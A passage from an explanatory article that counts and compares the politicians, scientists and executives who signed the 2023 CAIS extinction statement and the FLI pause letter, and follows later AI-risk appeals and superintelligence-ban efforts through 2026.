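The signatories also include people who were not politicians but had worked in government on nuclear weapons, cybersecurity or AI. Among them are Andy Weber and Allison Macfarlane, the former American defense and nuclear officials; Angela Kane, who had been the United Nations' high representative for disarmament; and Roberto Baldoni, who had been the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency. James Phillips, the former adviser to the British prime minister, and Eugenio Vargas Garcia, the Brazilian diplomat, signed both this statement and the FLI letter. Mark Beall, who had directed AI strategy and policy at the US Department of Defense, also signed. By 2026 he was president of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups supporting Lieu's kill switch bill, and he argued that a reliable way to stop AI systems would help American companies deploy them faster.

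## How many politicians signed, compared with scientists and executives?

The two lists together have 13 known politicians: five sitting office-holders, six former ones and two candidates. None is known to have signed both texts. Politicians make up about 1 percent of the longest known copy of the CAIS list and less than half a percent of the early FLI list. Scientists and executives outnumber them many times, but the exact ratio depends on where one stops counting and how one classifies people who both run companies and do research.

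### The first 50 names

The January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page shows 50 names, so the table compares them with the first 50 entries in *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog copy of the FLI list. The table counts company founders and senior managers as executives, and professors, other researchers and heads of university research centres as academics and researchers. "Others" are mostly staff of non-profits.

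| Group | CAIS statement | FLI letter |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and researchers | 25 | 26 |
| Executives | 20 | 12 |
| Politicians | 2 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 10 |

The politicians on the CAIS list are Lieu and Tang, who were both in office. Those in the first 50 names on the FLI list are Yang and Allen, who had run for office but never held it. Counting Allen as a professor instead leaves only one politician there.

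CAIS's labels don't separate scientists from executives. It lists Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, as an "AI Scientist" and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as an "Other Notable Figure". Ten of the 20 executives appear under each label. The "Other Notable Figures" also include Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

Some people belong in two groups. Ilya Sutskever signed as both co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI. Steve Omohundro appears on the FLI list as chief executive of Beneficial AI Research and on the CAIS list as a research scientist there. If the ten executives whom CAIS labels as AI scientists are counted as researchers instead, the CAIS column changes from 25 researchers and 20 executives to 35 and 10, while the number of politicians stays at two.

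### Longer lists

The first 50 names are a poor guide to the rest, because both organisations put prominent people at the top. The count also depends heavily on the cut-off. In the October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list, the first 49 names include two politicians and the first 60 include six, because Bhattarai is 50th, Kaljulaid is 51st, and Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron are a few places below.

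That copy has about 690 names. The eight politicians are 1.2 percent of them, and the five who were in office are 0.7 percent. All eight are among the first 84 names. CAIS may have moved politicians up the list because they were well known, or other politicians further down may have given a different occupation, as Martin Rees did. The copy is incomplete, so the share on the full list could be higher or lower.

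The five politicians make up 0.4 percent of the roughly 1,370 entries in early copies of the FLI list, and the three former office-holders make up 0.2 percent.

Few politicians signed partly because there are few politicians. The world has roughly 44,000 members of national parliaments and close to nine million researchers, and legislators make up at least as large a share of the CAIS list as of those two groups combined. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both organisations wanted well-known names and many politicians are well known.

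### Leaders who responded without signing

Some politicians responded publicly to the texts without signing them. After the CAIS statement, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that his government was looking at the issue very carefully and that he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before. President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that the risks had to be dealt with before anyone could seize the opportunities. Neither Sunak nor Jean-Pierre said whether AI might cause human extinction.

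The fullest response from politicians was an April 2023 letter about the FLI letter, signed by 12 members of the European Parliament. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR, and all had formal roles in negotiating the AI Act. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei were jointly in charge of it, eight others led on it for their groups, and two were responsible for committee opinions. That is more than twice as many sitting politicians as are known to have signed the FLI letter and the CAIS statement combined.

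The members agreed with the FLI letter's "core message", that powerful AI needed significant political attention, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They didn't endorse the pause. Instead they promised to write rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, into the AI Act. They also asked Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a global summit, AI companies to be more open with regulators, and countries, "including non-democratic ones", to exercise restraint.

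Tegmark was pleased anyway. According to The Jerusalem Post, he answered the charge of alarmism by saying, "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing." He added that a key goal of the letter had been to bring regulation into the mainstream, and that many people had kept quiet because they feared looking like "paranoid Luddites".

Much of what the members asked for happened. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. There was also a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although Sunak hosted it.

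### Did the organisers mainly ask experts?

Few politicians signed, most likely because the organisers were mainly looking for scientists and people from the industry. FLI had consulted AI experts and the heads of AI organisations on the text of its letter. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that academics and businesspeople made up most of the CAIS list, and mentioned Kaljulaid among a few other famous names. Tegmark seemed to confirm in 2025 that the debate had been narrow, saying in CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* that "in the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds."

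This is still indirect evidence, because nobody has published how many politicians either organisation asked. Eight signatures would mean politicians were very willing if CAIS had asked ten of them, but very reluctant if it had asked 500.

Later appeals provide a partial test, since their organisers had different contacts. In February 2024, FLI and The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, published a letter calling for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. The Elders (2024) show 50 signers on their page for the letter and describe 11 as former heads of state or government and three as former ministers. Nine of these 14 belong to The Elders.

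The 50 names are a selection from a longer list. Duncan (2024), in *Former world leaders call for long-view leadership on threats to humanity*, counted more than 130 signers at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* had 2,672 by September 2026. The organisers presumably chose the most eminent people for display, but the 2023 lists also put eminent people at the top. FLI was involved in both this letter and its own 2023 letter, so the difference suggests that a partner with political contacts matters a lot.

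None of the 50 is described as holding office, although Rees, again listed as a professor, still sat in the House of Lords. The letter also asked for very little on AI. It said that "we do not yet know how significant" the risks would be, and most of its specific requests were about other threats. A former president could therefore sign it without having any particular opinion on AI.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is a better test because it is only about AI. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, or what people must never do with it. Twelve of the first 50 names in its July 2026 copy are politicians, compared with two on each of the 2023 lists. Nine of the 12 had left office, including Tang and Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy. The other three were Anna Ascani, a vice-president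 of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, and Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones, both members of the House of Lords.

Three more sitting legislators appear further down: Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky of the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener of the California Senate. A longer list from May 2026, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, adds a member of the Swedish parliament and six more members of the European Parliament, bringing the total to at least 13 sitting legislators. The organisers also claim 11 former heads of state and ministers, ten of whom are easy to identify from the descriptions on the main page.

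The organisers had deliberately looked beyond AI researchers. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) describes the range of signers as "expanding beyond the AI scientific community" to economics, human rights and diplomacy. This fits the idea that politicians sign when someone seeks them out. But AI had also become a much bigger political issue by 2025, which could have produced the same result even if organisers hadn't changed how they recruited.

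### Was a pause too much to ask?

The early copies of the FLI letter list no sitting politicians. If sitting politicians had made up the same share of signatories as in the CAIS statement, a list of that length would have included about ten. The difference may be because politicians who backed a pause risked looking hostile to technology or careless about competition with China, whereas the CAIS statement proposed no specific action.

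The comparison is imperfect, however, because the FLI copies date from the first days of the campaign, while the CAIS copy includes signatures collected over more than a year. The two organisations also approached different people.

Tudorache told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist", though he also thought it a useful signal that the issue needed political attention. He was among the world's best-informed legislators on AI, so he didn't reject the pause out of ignorance. But he objected to the letter's arguments, and didn't say that signing it would have hurt him politically.

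Later appeals show that a strong demand does not necessarily keep politicians from signing. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, goes well beyond a six-month pause. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. CBS News reported that the former Irish president Mary Robinson and "several British and European parliamentarians" had signed, and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* also mentioned former members of Congress.

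It isn't possible to count all the politicians, scientists and executives who signed. The July 2026 copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives a total of 71,390 signatures without the names. Another of the institute's pages, from September 2026, gives 134,015.

In September 2026, more than 70 members of Britain's two Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning artificial superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and 15 were former ministers. Only three sitting British legislators are known to have signed the CAIS statement, which is far milder.

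The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had signed the CAIS statement. Unlike that statement, the letter was aimed at politicians and asked them to back a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days before the letter's date. Stan also reported that the government did not support the bill.

Even so, the 70 signers are only about one in twenty members of Parliament, counting both Houses. Serving ministers are unlikely to be among them, because ministers have to support government policy in public or resign. The political risk of signing therefore probably depends on a person's position as well as on the demand. This may be why so many of the politicians on all these lists are backbenchers, peers or retired leaders, but that is an inference, because politicians who decline to sign rarely explain why.

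### Did politicians have better options?

Scientists write open letters partly because they can't pass laws. Legislators and ministers can write bills, hold hearings and call summits, so signing a letter may seem to them a weak way to get something done. The best evidence for this explanation is that the members of the European Parliament who answered FLI were already negotiating a law.

Benifei and Lagodinsky later signed the red lines call, when the AI Act was already in force. The call asks for an international agreement, which members of the European Parliament cannot negotiate themselves. Politicians may sign letters mainly when they want something outside their own power, though neither man is known to have given this as his reason. Lieu signed the CAIS statement while also introducing bills, so having other options doesn't stop a politician from signing.

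On 10 August 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, telling them to "Pause AI development" (Sanders, 2026). He coupled the letter with a threat of legislation. He cited the OpenAI break-in that Lieu had written about and reports that researchers had used AI to create new viruses. He also quoted promises by all three companies to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous, and argued that the time had come to keep them.

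Sanders's request resembles the one in the FLI letter, but he set no time limit, did not say which models he meant, and was the only signer. The 2023 signers could only hope that governments would step in, while Sanders told the companies that if they did not act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will".

By September, Sanders had a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on efforts to ban the technology in both the United States and Britain. Resistbot's petition for the American bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as the bill's sponsors. According to the petition, the bill would create a new cabinet-level agency and pause advanced AI development until there were safety standards.

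A senator needs votes to carry out a threat, though, and Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* judged in August that AI legislation was unlikely to pass in that Congress, particularly if a progressive like Sanders led it. It expected bills meant mainly to send a message and, if the Democrats won back either chamber, investigations and subpoenas for technology executives.
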